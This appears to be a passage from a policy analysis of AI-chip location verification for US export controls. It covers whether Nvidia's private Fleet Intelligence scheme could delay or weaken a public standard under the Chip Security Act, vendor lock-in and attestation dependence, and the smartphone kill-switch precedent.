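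Nagino also warns that some tests could require companies to reveal secrets about how their technology works. Timing a chip's reply reveals very little about the chip, but testing how well the chip protects its key may require detailed knowledge of its design. Chipmakers might therefore agree to an international timing test much more readily than to an international laboratory test of key protection.

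### Partial protection and false assurance

Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check is useful if it makes evasion more expensive, even if evasion remains possible, and that BIS has too few resources to wait for something better. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, but they expect a resource gap to remain even if Congress grants it. They think the most viable schemes are those in which companies work alongside BIS.

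How much protection this gives depends on how the added cost compares with the smuggler's profit. The CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion into China in 2024, or about $36,000 to $50,000 per chip. At those prices, the 2,400 chips in the Malaysian case that CNAS described would be worth roughly $86 million to $120 million. The most expensive private fibre line in IAPS's estimates costs $117,000 a month, or $1.4 million a year. If such a line could defeat a badly calibrated location check, the owner of a shipment that size would spend less than 2% of the chips' value on it each year. Someone smuggling 20 chips would spend more on the line in a year than the chips are worth. A weak check may therefore deter small smugglers but have little effect on large ones.

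A weak check can also do harm if officials trust it too much. Mueller and Yoo warn that a premature standard may give "only the illusion of safety or security". Avellar and Grunewald recommend using delay-based checks as a first line of detection, then sending inspectors or arranging a video inspection when something looks wrong. This is a sensible use of scarce staff, but chips that pass will attract less attention, so a smuggler who can fake a pass would be safer than before the check existed. Avellar and Grunewald also note that owners could stage a video inspection or generate false footage with AI.

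The larger danger is that governments will allow more exports because the check exists. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States exports 100,000 chips to a region and smugglers divert 5% of them, or 5,000. A private check then cuts the rate by 30%, to 3.5%. If exports stay the same, smugglers get 3,500 chips. If the check reassures officials and they double exports to 200,000, smugglers get 7,000, which is 2,000 more than with no check. With these numbers, the check stops reducing the total once exports grow by more than about 43%. The additional legal sales have value of their own, and a government might accept some diversion to get them, but it should do so knowingly.

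Officials can't judge the risk without knowing how accurate the check is. On that point, an Nvidia official told Reuters only that the software would locate chips about as well as other internet-based services do. Mueller and Yoo want the government to punish companies that falsely claim to follow a standard, which can work only if the standard contains claims specific enough to be false.

### When the alternative is a later public rule

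"Better than none" assumes that without an industry standard there would be no standard at all. That is sometimes true, but with the Chip Security Act close to passing, the alternative may be a public standard that arrives later. In that case, an industry standard provides some protection in the meantime, but it could delay the public standard if officials decide that the problem is less urgent.

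A simple calculation shows how long a private standard would have to delay a public one to cancel its own benefit. Let a public standard provide 1 unit of protection a year and a private standard provide *b* units, so that *b* = 0.3 means 30% as much. The public standard starts in *T* years if there is no private standard, and *d* years later if there is one. For now, the calculation assumes that the private standard works from the first day, adds no protection once the public one begins, and has no other effects.

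The private standard then provides *b* units a year for *T* + *d* years, at the cost of *d* years of full public protection:

net gain = *b*(*T* + *d*) − *d*

The gain is positive only if:

*d* < *bT* ÷ (1 − *b*)

With *b* = 0.3 and *T* = 2, the break-even delay is 0.6 ÷ 0.7 = 0.86 years, or about 10 months. If the private standard delays the public one by six months, it provides 0.75 units and the delay loses 0.5, so starting with the private standard is worthwhile. If the delay is 18 months, the private standard provides 1.05 units but the delay loses 1.5, so waiting would be better.

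The table gives the longest delay, in months, for which starting with a private standard is still worthwhile. All values here and below are illustrative, because nobody has measured *b* for any chip standard.

| Private protection (*b*) | Public standard due in 1 year | Due in 2 years | Due in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 10 | 26 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 60 |

If the president signed the Chip Security Act in late December 2026 and Commerce met its deadline, the public standard would be about a year away. A private standard 30% as good could then justify delaying the public one by only five months, or by about two and a half months if the private standard took six months to set up.

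*b* depends heavily on coverage. If a private check is 60% as effective as the public one on the chips it covers, and it covers half of the chips that the public standard would, *b* is 0.3. If it covers 3%, roughly Fleet Intelligence's share of recent chips before Nvidia made it compulsory for foreign neoclouds, *b* is 0.018. With the public standard due in two years, a two-week delay to it would then cancel the benefit.

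False assurance can make *b* negative. In the example with doubled exports, smugglers got 2,000 more chips than they would have with no check. If the public standard would have stopped all 5,000 original diversions, *b* would be −0.4. A private standard with a negative *b* does harm even if it causes no delay, so it could be worthwhile only if it brought the public standard forward. If *b* were −0.1 and *T* were 2, the public standard would have to arrive a little over two months earlier. That could happen, because a working private tool makes it harder for industry to claim that no check is feasible.

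A private standard might also weaken the public one that follows, for example if Commerce copied a lenient pass mark. The loss would last as long as the public standard did. With *b* = 0.3, *T* = 2 and no delay, the private standard provides 0.6 units before the public one starts. If the public standard is 10% weaker, the loss cancels that gain after six years. With a six-month delay as well, it does so after two and a half years.

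Private standards do much better in this calculation if the public one may never arrive. This is a realistic possibility, since BIS withdrew its diffusion rule two days before most of it was due to take effect. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a public standard starting in two years and a 50% chance of none within ten. Without a private standard, the expected protection over the decade is 4 units, half of the eight years that a public standard would cover. A private standard with *b* = 0.3 would provide 3 units on its own. It would reduce expected protection only if it cut the chance of a public standard from 50% to below about 18%, assuming any public standard still arrived on time and at full strength.

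The value of *b* may also depend on the prospect of a public rule. Mueller and Yoo expect companies to adopt stricter standards when they fear regulation, and want governments to keep that threat credible. Consistent with this, Nvidia announced its compulsory scheme under pressure from Washington. If Congress stopped considering regulation because of the scheme, Nvidia would have less reason to keep the scheme strict.

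## How a private standard can tie buyers and regulators to one vendor

If Nvidia let its scheme weaken once the threat of regulation had passed, customers and officials might want to replace it but find that switching would cost them more than they would gain from a better standard. Economists call this lock-in. It can affect both companies that buy AI chips and regulators that check those chips with the vendor's own tool.

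### Where lock-in comes from

Many standards become more useful as more people adopt them. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and may drive on either side of the road. If slightly more drivers happen to choose the left, keeping left becomes safer, so others follow until everyone does it. A chance event at the right moment, such as a dog running into the road, could decide which side wins. That side may not be the better one, and small rewards to individual drivers won't make them switch.

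Technologies can also improve with use, because engineers learn how earlier versions fail. Fleet Intelligence could improve this way, since each added GPU gives Nvidia more data for predicting faults.

Arthur models a contest between two technologies, A and B. Half the adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Suppose, for illustration, that people who prefer A value it at 10 units more than B, and that each existing user of a technology adds 1 unit to its value. Once B is more than 10 users ahead, even people who prefer A will choose B, so its lead can only grow. One technology eventually gains a lead of that size by chance.

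Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not dislodge the dominant technology. Lock-in can get worse if people adopt a technology simply because they expect others to.

### Why no buyer moves first

Suppose that chip buyers can choose between a vendor's standard and an open one, and that each buyer's payoff is:

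payoff = quality + 5 × market share

Suppose the vendor's standard has a quality of 5 and 80% of the market, which adds a network benefit of 4, so each of its buyers gets 9. The open standard has a quality of 7 but only 20% of the market, which adds a network benefit of 1, so each of its buyers gets 8. A buyer who leaves the vendor gains 2 units of quality but loses 3 units of network benefit. No buyer therefore switches alone, although everyone would get 12 if all buyers used the open standard and only 10 if all used the vendor's.

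| Open standard's share | Payoff from open standard | Payoff from vendor's standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 10 |
| 20% | 8 | 9 |
| 30% | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 40% | 9 | 8 |
| 100% | 12 | 5 |

The open standard doesn't need a majority to win. If *x* is its share, a buyer prefers it when:

7 + 5*x* > 5 + 5(1 − *x*), or *x* > 0.3

Buyers with a tenth of the market could bring the open standard to 30% by moving together, and any further gain in share would then make it the better choice for everyone else. But until others followed, the buyers who moved first would get 8.5 instead of 9. Farrell and Saloner's *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986) finds the same problem when an industry has to change standards gradually, because early adopters bear most of the burden of incompatibility. Buyers with a fifth of the market would avoid that loss by moving together, since they would bring the open standard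 to 40%, where it gives them 9.

The vendor can make switching harder by cutting its price. A discount worth 2 units would raise the necessary share from 30% to 50%. Farrell and Saloner show that even a temporary price cut can keep a competitor out permanently. Fleet Intelligence is already free, so a competing service can't win customers by charging less.

Buyers are not always locked in to an inferior standard. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Farrell and Saloner (1985) find that firms with identical preferences and complete information will not stay with one, but firms that are unsure what the others want may. In the example, a few large cloud companies could remove much of that uncertainty by announcing together that they will switch.

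### How common is harmful lock-in?

Liebowitz and Margolis argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that harmful lock-in is much rarer than the theory suggests. An early choice may persist without doing any harm. It may also turn out to be worse than an alternative nobody knew about at the time, which is unfortunate but not a market failure. They count lock-in as a market failure only if people could have recognised and feasibly adopted an option that was better even after switching costs. In the example, if switching cost each of the vendor's users 5 units, they would be right to stay, because moving together would gain each of them only 3.

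Their main case is the contest between Betamax and VHS, two home video formats. Sony began selling Betamax in 1975 and had the US market almost to itself for nearly two years. In 1977 RCA began selling VHS machines that could record for four hours, while Betamax could record for only two. VHS was outselling Betamax within months. Buyers evidently cared more about recording time than about Sony's early lead.

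Liebowitz and Margolis also point out that the owner of a better technology can pay people to adopt it early and recover the money later. They use an example of Arthur's in which the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from technology B, although B becomes better once enough people use it. With 100 eventual adopters, they calculate that an owner of B could profitably spend up to 2,090 on attracting them and an owner of A only 1,450, so B should win.

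Nvidia may have an advantage in chip checking, whether or not its standard is better, because it owns the standard and can afford to give the checking service away. An open standard has no single owner to subsidise it. A consortium or a government could pay, but each potential funder would prefer that someone else did.

The video example is also a poor guide to location checks because VHS gave buyers what they wanted. Chip buyers gain little from a check that is harder for smugglers to fool, and may prefer one that is cheap and unobtrusive. Even if all of them were free to switch, they could still choose a weak standard.

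Liebowitz and Margolis are right that lock-in requires a better alternative to exist. No developed public or consortium standard for chip location exists yet, so nobody is locked in to an inferior one today. That could change if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) built its rules, records and staff training around one company's tool.

### CUDA, NVLink and UALink

Nvidia's history suggests that AI hardware customers can escape lock-in, but at considerable expense. CUDA, its platform for programming GPUs, dates from 2007. Researchers wrote software for it, and later researchers bought Nvidia chips to run that software, which gave programmers more reason to write for CUDA. Mueller and Yoo call it "virtually indispensable" at one point for training and running advanced models.

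A January 2025 report cast doubt on CUDA's hold because the Chinese company DeepSeek had written some functions in PTX instead. But PTX is Nvidia's own lower-level language, so DeepSeek was still using Nvidia's chips. Google has gone further by training its Gemini models on its own TPUs, which don't use CUDA, but few companies have the money and engineers to do that.

Nvidia's licences can make it harder for customers to switch vendors. The licence for NMX-M, a data-centre program, forbids users to reverse-engineer the program's output in order to translate it for another company's platform. Nvidia's evaluation licence bars users from developing competing products with the licensed software.

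A newer contest is over the links that let many chips work together on one AI model. Nvidia introduced its link, NVLink, in 2016. In May 2024, AMD, Intel, Google, Microsoft, Meta and others announced an open alternative, UALink. They published its first specification, for connecting up to 1,024 AI chips, in April 2025. The next month Nvidia announced NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies connect their own processors through NVLink as long as the system also includes Nvidia parts. Intel and Amazon, both members of the UALink group, later announced plans to use NVLink in some of their products.

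*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists several ways companies make products work together, including negotiating in a standards body, following a leader, and supporting more than one standard. Intel and Amazon seem to be trying all three. Their plans show that a company can join an open standard and still adopt Nvidia's, and that Nvidia will partly open its technology while keeping control of it, but it isn't clear from the plans which link buyers will prefer.

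A customer can stop using CUDA or NVLink by rewriting software or buying different equipment, but it can't replace the key inside an Nvidia chip it already owns.

### What a chip check needs from Nvidia

Gu and colleagues explain that checking an H100's identity involves a chain of five certificates. Two come from the chip and three from Nvidia's driver. The last is a root certificate that Nvidia signs itself, so anyone who accepts the chip's identity is trusting Nvidia. A regulator that rejected this certificate would have no ready way to tell a genuine Nvidia chip from an imitation.

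The verifier also needs Nvidia's reference values to judge the chip's firmware and configuration. According to Nvidia, these values cover hardware settings, firmware, the chip's state at start-up and while running, driver code, and a block of proprietary data. An outsider without the source code can see that a measurement has changed but can't easily tell whether the change is harmless.

Even a saved copy of the reference values may become unusable when its certificates expire. In a sample result published by Intel (2026), the certificate for the chip's report is valid until the end of the year 9999, but the certificates for the driver and start-up firmware values expire in late 2027. A verifier that enforces those dates will then need new certificates from Nvidia.

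Intel's service leaves GPU checks to Nvidia by default. If Nvidia's checking service is unavailable, Intel's returns an error instead of a result, even for the processor. Intel also offers a local GPU verifier that works through such outages, but it still relies on Nvidia's services for reference values and certificate status. The academic system *EnclaveX* needs the same two services.

Nvidia's attestation service records each GPU's unique identity, along with IP addresses, which give a rough location. Nvidia says in its notice that it uses the data to provide the service and for security, debugging and troubleshooting, and deletes it when it is no longer needed for those purposes. The notice doesn't mention export enforcement. If BIS used the service for an investigation, Nvidia could learn which chips BIS was checking.

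The open-source agent in Fleet Intelligence removes none of these dependencies. Anyone can rewrite the agent to send its evidence to a different verifier, but the chip still signs its report with a key that Nvidia certified, and the new verifier still needs Nvidia's reference values to interpret that report. If the customer uses Nvidia's verifier, Nvidia also receives the data.

### When the regulator relies on the vendor

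Nvidia describes attestation as "independent confirmation" that a system is authentic and unmodified. The check is independent of the machine's operator, which is what a cloud customer usually wants, but not of Nvidia, whose exports BIS regulates.

Nvidia's control of the approved firmware list could cause trouble even if Nvidia never lied. Suppose one firmware version lets owners fake a location reply. If Nvidia removes it from the list at once, honest customers' chips fail verification until they update, and Nvidia has to deal with the complaints. If it waits, smugglers can keep cheating. Nvidia makes this decision, even though a regulator might prefer to remove the version at once.

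Relying on Nvidia also makes the company harder to punish. BIS could restrict Nvidia's exports after a serious breach, but it would still need Nvidia's help to check chips already abroad. If investigators examined whether Nvidia had ignored diversion by an important customer, much of the technical evidence would come from Nvidia.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security has some power over Nvidia, because an American company must answer the bureau's demands for records and faces penalties for false statements. Other governments have less power. Malaysia, for example, might have to check the GPUs in its own data centres through a foreign company's service, under terms it did not negotiate.

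### Published formats and independent verifiers

Nvidia gives up little by publishing the formats for messages and reference values, and doing so makes its chips easier to use. It has already published much of this, but it still decides which values go in the reference files.

An independent verifier would reduce the dependence further if it kept its own copies of the values. BIS could require Nvidia to deliver a new set with each firmware release, along with certificates that stay valid as long as the chips are in service. Checks could then continue during an outage, and Nvidia wouldn't see which chips BIS was examining. Nvidia would have some extra work and would lose some data about its customers. BIS would need its own staff and computers, and would still have to ask Nvidia whether any certificate had been compromised.

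BIS could also require exporters to record each chip's public key, which can be used to check the chip's signatures but not to create them, before shipment. BIS could then recognise the chip later without relying on Nvidia's root certificate, although it would still have to trust that Nvidia had kept no copy of the secret key.

An independent verifier still couldn't tell whether the reference values described safe firmware. That would require a review of the source code. Nvidia might accept one if it were confidential, like the reviews under OCP's S.A.F.E. programme.

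*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) proposes regional attestation authorities under bodies such as the African Union and ASEAN, so that rich countries would not be the only ones controlling verification. The authorities would run checks, settle disputes and adapt standards to local rules. This would give smaller countries more say, but the authorities would at first still need Nvidia's keys and reference values.

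Alpay and Alpay identify a GPU without the vendor's key, by measuring small differences in how quickly its memory responds. An ordinary cloud customer can use their method without Nvidia's cooperation. But timing differences don't prove which firmware a chip is running, and the location test is better at rejecting false claims about where a chip is than at confirming true ones. The method could be a useful supplement to signed evidence, but it doesn't replace it.

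### Vendor-neutral roots of trust

A company can build Caliptra, the shared root-of-trust design, into its chips and still issue the certificates and approve the firmware itself. A root of trust is neutral only if no single company controls those decisions.

*Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) goes further and proposes dividing control of its guarantee processor, a second chip that would monitor an AI chip. The processor would accept new firmware only if enough authorised parties had signed it, and would send out no information without the owner's permission. If someone tried to open its tamper-proof enclosure, the system would erase its secrets and permanently disable the AI chip.

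If *k* of *n* parties must sign an update, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block it by refusing. With five parties and three required signatures, the vendor can't change the rules alone, but any three parties can stop an urgent repair. Requiring four signatures makes it harder to push through a bad update but lets any two parties block a good one.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might stop working unless they receive an update every three months or so. If a dispute among the signatories blocked an update, honest customers' computers could shut down. The proposal would let chips return to a permanently approved set of basic rules, so that the signatories could not force ever stricter rules on owners. This would also keep chips running during a dispute, but a smuggler could use it to avoid a new location check unless the basic rules already included one.

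This remedy would require the most from Nvidia, which would have to redesign its products, open part of its supply chain to inspection and give up sole control over updates. Petrie and colleagues expect the research and development to take several years, and don't yet know how secure the result would be or how much it would reduce performance for the price. Gomes considers adoption a bigger obstacle than technical feasibility, since so few companies design and manufacture advanced chips. A neutral root would also do little for the chips already in use.

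### Licence terms

A verifier may need Nvidia's permission as well as its data. Under terms published by Nvidia (2025), the free research version of the attestation service is only for internal testing and development. Customers need written approval to use its output to develop or provide a competing product. Nvidia's *End-user License Agreement* requires a company to buy a commercial licence before offering the attestation software as part of a paid service, so an independent testing company would have to buy a licence from the firm whose chips it was judging.

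BIS could accept Nvidia's tool only if Nvidia agreed to license it to any qualified verifier at a reasonable price and not to cancel a licence because of an unfavourable result. Researchers would also need the right to publish their tests. The NMX-M licence forbids users to disclose benchmark results. If a location tool's licence had a similar clause, nobody could publish how often the tool was wrong without Nvidia's consent.

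Under these terms, Nvidia would give up some fees and some control over criticism. Verifiers would gain lawful access to Nvidia's services, but the terms would not give them an alternative if the services failed or the reference values were wrong.

### Competition law

A competition authority could order a dominant company to share technical information or license its technology to rivals. European regulators were looking at CUDA in 2024, according to a news report that Mueller and Yoo cite. An order covering attestation could be very expensive for Nvidia, which might have to support competing verifiers and pay a fine if it had broken the law.

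Violations are hard to prove because competition law generally punishes the abuse of market power, not its possession. Economists also disagree about how often lock-in does real harm. Liebowitz and Margolis (2013) note in *The Troubled Path of the Lock-In Movement* that lock-in theories soon appeared in competition cases, most famously against Microsoft, and restate their objections to the evidence for those theories.

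Such cases are also slow. The European Commission received a complaint in 1998 that Microsoft was withholding information rivals needed to make their servers work with Windows. In 2004 it ordered Microsoft to disclose the information, and a court upheld the order in 2007. Nvidia would release several generations of chips in those nine years.

Even a successful competition case might not protect export controls, because rival verifiers might compete to offer chip owners the least demanding check. The case would protect competing companies and their customers. A competition authority might also struggle to hold Nvidia responsible for customers' dependence on its tool if the Commerce Department had told them to use it.

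## Whether private standards delay or weaken public ones

A private standard can affect whether a government makes a rule at all, and how strict the rule is. Voters and legislators may stop asking for a rule because companies already seem to be dealing with the problem. Officials may copy the industry's text, weak points included, or may never hire anyone who could write a better one. All of these are forms of pre-emption, which here means that private action makes a public rule less likely, later or weaker. (US lawyers also use the word for federal law overriding state law, which is a different matter.)

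A private standard can also speed up or strengthen a public one. Once companies have shown they can do something, it becomes harder for them to argue that a law requiring it is impractical.

### When companies act before the law does

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explain why a company might restrain itself when no law requires it to. Their model treats politics as something citizens can enter, at a cost, and has three moves:

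1. Companies decide how far to restrain themselves.
2. Citizens see what the companies have done and decide whether to campaign for a law, which takes time and money.
3. If citizens campaign, the two sides lobby against each other, and the outcome determines how strict the law is. If citizens stay out, the voluntary measures stand.

Companies look ahead to the last two moves when they make the first. A simplified version with invented numbers shows what they would offer. Let *P* be the value to citizens of the law they would win, *c* the cost of campaigning for it, and *v* the value of the voluntary measures. Citizens campaign only if:

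*P* − *c* > *v*

If *P* is 10 and *c* is 4, a campaign leaves citizens with 6. Companies can therefore prevent the campaign by offering voluntary measures worth 6 to citizens. Suppose those measures cost the companies 5, while the law would cost them 9 and the lobbying another 2. The companies save 6, and citizens are exactly as well off as after a campaign.

Pre-emption can therefore raise total welfare even when the voluntary standard is weaker than the law, because neither side spends resources on a political fight. Maxwell and colleagues identify conditions under which pre-emption leaves both sides at least as well off. In their model, the companies' early investment also improves what citizens would get if they campaigned. If it raised *P* from 10 to 11, for example, the companies would have to offer 7, and citizens would be 1 unit better off.

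When campaigning is expensive, companies can prevent a campaign with a small concession. If *c* is 9, they need to offer only 1. Citizens are no worse off than if they had campaigned, but they get very little of what they wanted.

Citizens can end up worse off if the voluntary measures make a later campaign less productive. Suppose that legislators lose interest once a private scheme exists, so that *P* falls from 10 to 8. An offer worth 4 is then enough to keep citizens from campaigning, and they end up with 2 units less than if the companies had done nothing. Citizens also lose if they overrate the scheme. If they think it is worth 6 when it is worth 2, they give up a campaign that would have left them 4 units better off.

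There is a serious risk of overrating chip location checks, because Nvidia has not published the timing method or error rate of its own check. A legislator who wanted to compare that check with a public standard would have to guess *v*.

Maxwell and colleagues also examined releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that a stronger threat led companies to reduce their releases. That supports the first move of the model, but it doesn't show that legislators then dropped laws they would otherwise have passed.

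A later model, *Private Politics and Public Regulation* by Egorov and Harstad (2017), adds boycotts and follows the contest over time. In the model, self-regulation saves the government administrative costs but also causes delays. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* cautions that the benefits of avoiding a law may be smaller than those the law would have brought, and that they depend on companies making a genuine effort, not just appearing to.

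### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

One assumption of the model is that voluntary action reduces the demand for laws. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this assumption in experiments on voters, government officials, and activists reached with the help of the conservation group Audubon. Across six environmental issues, they measured whether participants still wanted the government to impose something stricter when companies had voluntarily agreed to limit a harmful practice.

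Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation. The result for officials and activists matters most, because they follow these issues and would seem less likely to be swayed by a small concession. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

As Malhotra explained for Stanford GSB (2019), such programmes are usually explained as a way to improve a company's image with customers and employees, but some evidence suggests that consumers care mostly about price. This gave him a reason to look for a political motive, since a company that earns little goodwill from customers may still gain by avoiding a law.

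These experiments are the best evidence that pre-emption affects people's opinions, but they can't show how often it changes what a legislature does. An official who feels less urgency in a survey may still vote for a bill if party leaders, a scandal or a foreign rival give them another reason. Export controls also involve a different public from plastic or pesticides, because the people pressing for chip location checks are mostly members of Congress and security specialists, who want to stop the Chinese military from getting the chips.

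The finding about full participation suggests that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence should have less effect than an industry-wide scheme, because it covers only one company's chips and is compulsory only for some of that company's foreign customers. But Nvidia sells such a large share of AI chips that legislators might treat its participation as nearly the whole industry's.

### When the industry's text becomes the rule

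A government that does make a rule may take its wording from an industry standard. This saves work, but it means that much of the political contest over the rule takes place in the committee that writes the standard.

Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied who wins contests over international private standards in *The New Global Rulers* (2011). They surveyed companies about three private bodies: ISO and IEC, which write product standards, and the International Accounting Standards Board. They found that money and technical skill are necessary but don't decide the outcome. A company also has to learn what a committee is planning while the draft is still easy to change, and speak through a national organisation that the committee takes seriously.

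European companies had an advantage over American ones in product standards because a typical European country has one recognised national standards body, which gathers its industry's views and takes them to ISO or IEC. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations, so its companies often heard about proposed standards late and lacked a common position. In accounting, American companies had the advantage, because the United States had a single dominant standard-setter and many European countries did not.

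Nvidia's size therefore wouldn't guarantee it control of an international committee on chip location. It would have much more influence over a rule that the Commerce Department wrote within a year. Nvidia wouldn't need the agreement of a committee of rivals, and it would be involved from the start with a tool already running on customers' machines. Büthe and Mattli's emphasis on timing suggests that this early start would be a large advantage.

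Control over a standard continues after the text is finished, as the US Supreme Court's decision in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) shows. ASME is a non-profit society whose volunteers write a safety code for boilers, which 46 states and all but one Canadian province had adopted by the time of the case. One provision required boilers to cut off their fuel automatically when the water level fell too low.

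McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these cut-off devices for decades. In 1971 a newer company, Hydrolevel, won over one of McDonnell & Miller's important customers with a device that included a time delay. A McDonnell & Miller vice-president was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman and prepared a letter asking ASME about devices with time delays.

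ASME's staff sent the question to the chairman, who had helped draft it. The reply he wrote went out on ASME's stationery and implied that such devices were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then used the reply to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's product.

The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that ASME was liable under antitrust law because its volunteers had acted with its apparent authority, even though ASME had not approved the scheme or gained from it. In 2004, Congress reduced this risk by letting standards organisations that notify the government of their activities limit their liability to actual damages, instead of the triple damages that antitrust law normally allows.

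In the Hydrolevel case, people hurt a competitor by changing what customers thought the boiler code meant, without changing its text. A chip location standard would raise many similar questions of interpretation, such as whether AMD's way of signing a reply satisfies a requirement written with Nvidia's chips in mind. If BIS adopts a private standard, it could keep the power to interpret the standard, or require the standards body to publish every interpretation and stop companies from ruling on their rivals' products.

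### When the people who understand the problem work for industry

Officials can also defer to industry because they lack their own technical experts. Congress had this problem before the Chip Security Act existed. Representative Bill Foster, who later cosponsored it, told Reuters that he had enough information to begin detailed discussions with chip and module makers about how they would "actually implement this". Few legislators could hold such discussions, but Foster has a PhD in physics and a background in chip design, according to Legis1.

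The industry's trade association publicly doubted that the requirements were feasible, while Nvidia, on Foster's account, privately accepted that they were. *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), an Infobae article relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that Foster didn't ask why the company wasn't adopting tracking tools voluntarily if it had the means. If his account is accurate, Nvidia could have settled in writing a question that Congress debated for more than a year.

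Outside researchers supplied some of the information officials lacked. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy worked out how the timing method would perform and what it would cost. In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded that having chips signal their position was the cheapest method the Act would allow, according to Infobae. MIT Technology Review considered it the hardest to evade.

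These groups can test only published ideas. They don't write regulations or run checks, and BIS would have few people to do either. Nvidia, meanwhile, is creating three senior posts that report directly to its chief executive, Jensen Huang: a chief compliance officer, a chief security officer and a vice-president for global intelligence and national security. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* listed them on the eve of his first meeting with congressional committees.

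It is unclear how much private standards contribute to the government's shortage of experts. BIS had too few staff long before Nvidia built its tool. But a working tool gives Congress a reason not to pay for a public laboratory, and the longer Nvidia runs the only system, the larger its share of the experience will be.

### Smartphone locks: a pledge and then a law

In the early 2010s, smartphone theft was so common in American cities that prosecutors began pressing manufacturers for a "kill switch", which would let owners make a stolen phone useless. In June 2013, New York's attorney general and San Francisco's district attorney launched a campaign called Secure Our Smartphones. That September, Apple introduced Activation Lock, which stops anyone from reactivating a locked iPhone without the owner's password. This private feature showed that a kill switch was possible, but owners had to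 turn it on.

State legislators then proposed to require a kill switch in smartphones. On 15 April 2014 CTIA, the US wireless industry's trade association, announced a voluntary commitment signed by companies including Apple, Google, Samsung, Microsoft and the four largest US mobile networks. Nine days later, California's bill fell two votes short in the state Senate.

In early May the bill's sponsor brought it back with amendments that removed tablets and moved its starting date from January to July 2015, the month set in the industry's pledge. Apple and Microsoft dropped their opposition, the Senate passed the bill, and the governor signed it in August. Minnesota had already passed its own law in May.

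The pledge and the California law covered much the same function, but they differed in what they left up to the owner and in the consequences for companies that ignored them.

| | Industry pledge, April 2014 | California law, August 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Phones | New models first made after July 2015 for US retail sale, from companies that signed | Phones made from 1 July 2015 and sold in California |
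| Supply | Already on the phone, or available as a free download | On the phone when sold |
| Activation | No requirement to prompt the owner | Phone must prompt the owner during initial setup; the owner can decline |
| Function | Lock the phone, erase its data remotely and, where technically feasible, prevent reactivation | Disable essential features, survive a reset and prevent reactivation; no duty to erase data |
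| Penalty | None | $500 to $2,500 for each phone knowingly sold in breach |

The prompt was probably the most important addition. A thief usually can't tell whether a phone has a working lock, so the feature deters theft best when nearly every phone has it turned on. A lock that only careful owners download protects those owners but does much less to reduce the value of stolen phones in general. The pledge did offer remote erasure, which the law did not.

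The pledge didn't prevent the law, though it may have delayed it. The first vote failed just after the pledge, but the Senate passed the bill two weeks later, and nobody can tell how the first vote would have gone without the pledge. The final law also had the same starting month as the pledge, so the industry seems to have kept the date it wanted even though it lost the argument against a mandate.

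### Did the locks reduce theft?

Secure Our Smartphones reported that robberies of iPhones fell by 38% in San Francisco and 24% in London in the six months after Apple introduced Activation Lock, compared with the six months before. Robberies of Samsung phones, which didn't yet have a comparable lock, rose by 12% in San Francisco and 3% in London. Consumer Reports estimated from national surveys that thieves stole 3.1 million phones in the United States in 2013 and 2.1 million in 2014, a fall of about a third.

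The comparison with Samsung is useful because a general fall in street crime should have reduced thefts of both brands. But it also suggests that some thieves switched to phones without a lock, in which case total theft fell less than the iPhone figures imply. The two six-month periods covered different seasons, and the mix of phones in use was changing. The national estimate comes from surveys and doesn't separate locked phones from others.

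These numbers are evidence about Apple's own feature, not about the pledge or the law, both of which applied only from July 2015. To isolate the law's effect, researchers would need to compare thefts in California and Minnesota with thefts in similar states that had no such law. Even this comparison would be difficult, because manufacturers sell the same phones across the country, so a requirement in one large state changes the phones sold in every state.

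Chips also differ from phones in what some of their owners want. Phone owners wanted the lock and needed only a reminder to turn it on. A setup prompt would also work for chip owners who forget, but not for a smuggler, who wants the location check to fail. California's law is a good precedent for turning an industry feature into a mandate, but it is a poor guide to how well a mandatory location check would work.

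### What industry said about the Chip Security Act

The bill's sponsors argued in May 2025 that the technology for location checks already existed. In July, the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other trade bodies wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee to object to the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes their request for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before Congress legislated. They also warned that the bill might cost too much and still fail to achieve its goals.

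They asked Congress to wait until industry and government had worked out whether a standard was possible, without claiming that a private standard already dealt with smuggling. With no deadline, the wait could have postponed the law for years, and the companies whose products it would cover would have supplied much of the evidence.

Nvidia concentrated on two other arguments. The first was that there was barely any chip diversion to address. Huang said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and Infobae reported that in October 2026 the company was still dismissing the cases found by authorities and journalists as insignificant. The second argument concerned trust. After Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips, Nvidia said there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Taipei Times, 2025). That is a sound objection to a hidden switch, but Transformer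 points out that neither timing checks nor the Act needed one. Nvidia seems to have worried that foreign buyers would not see the difference.

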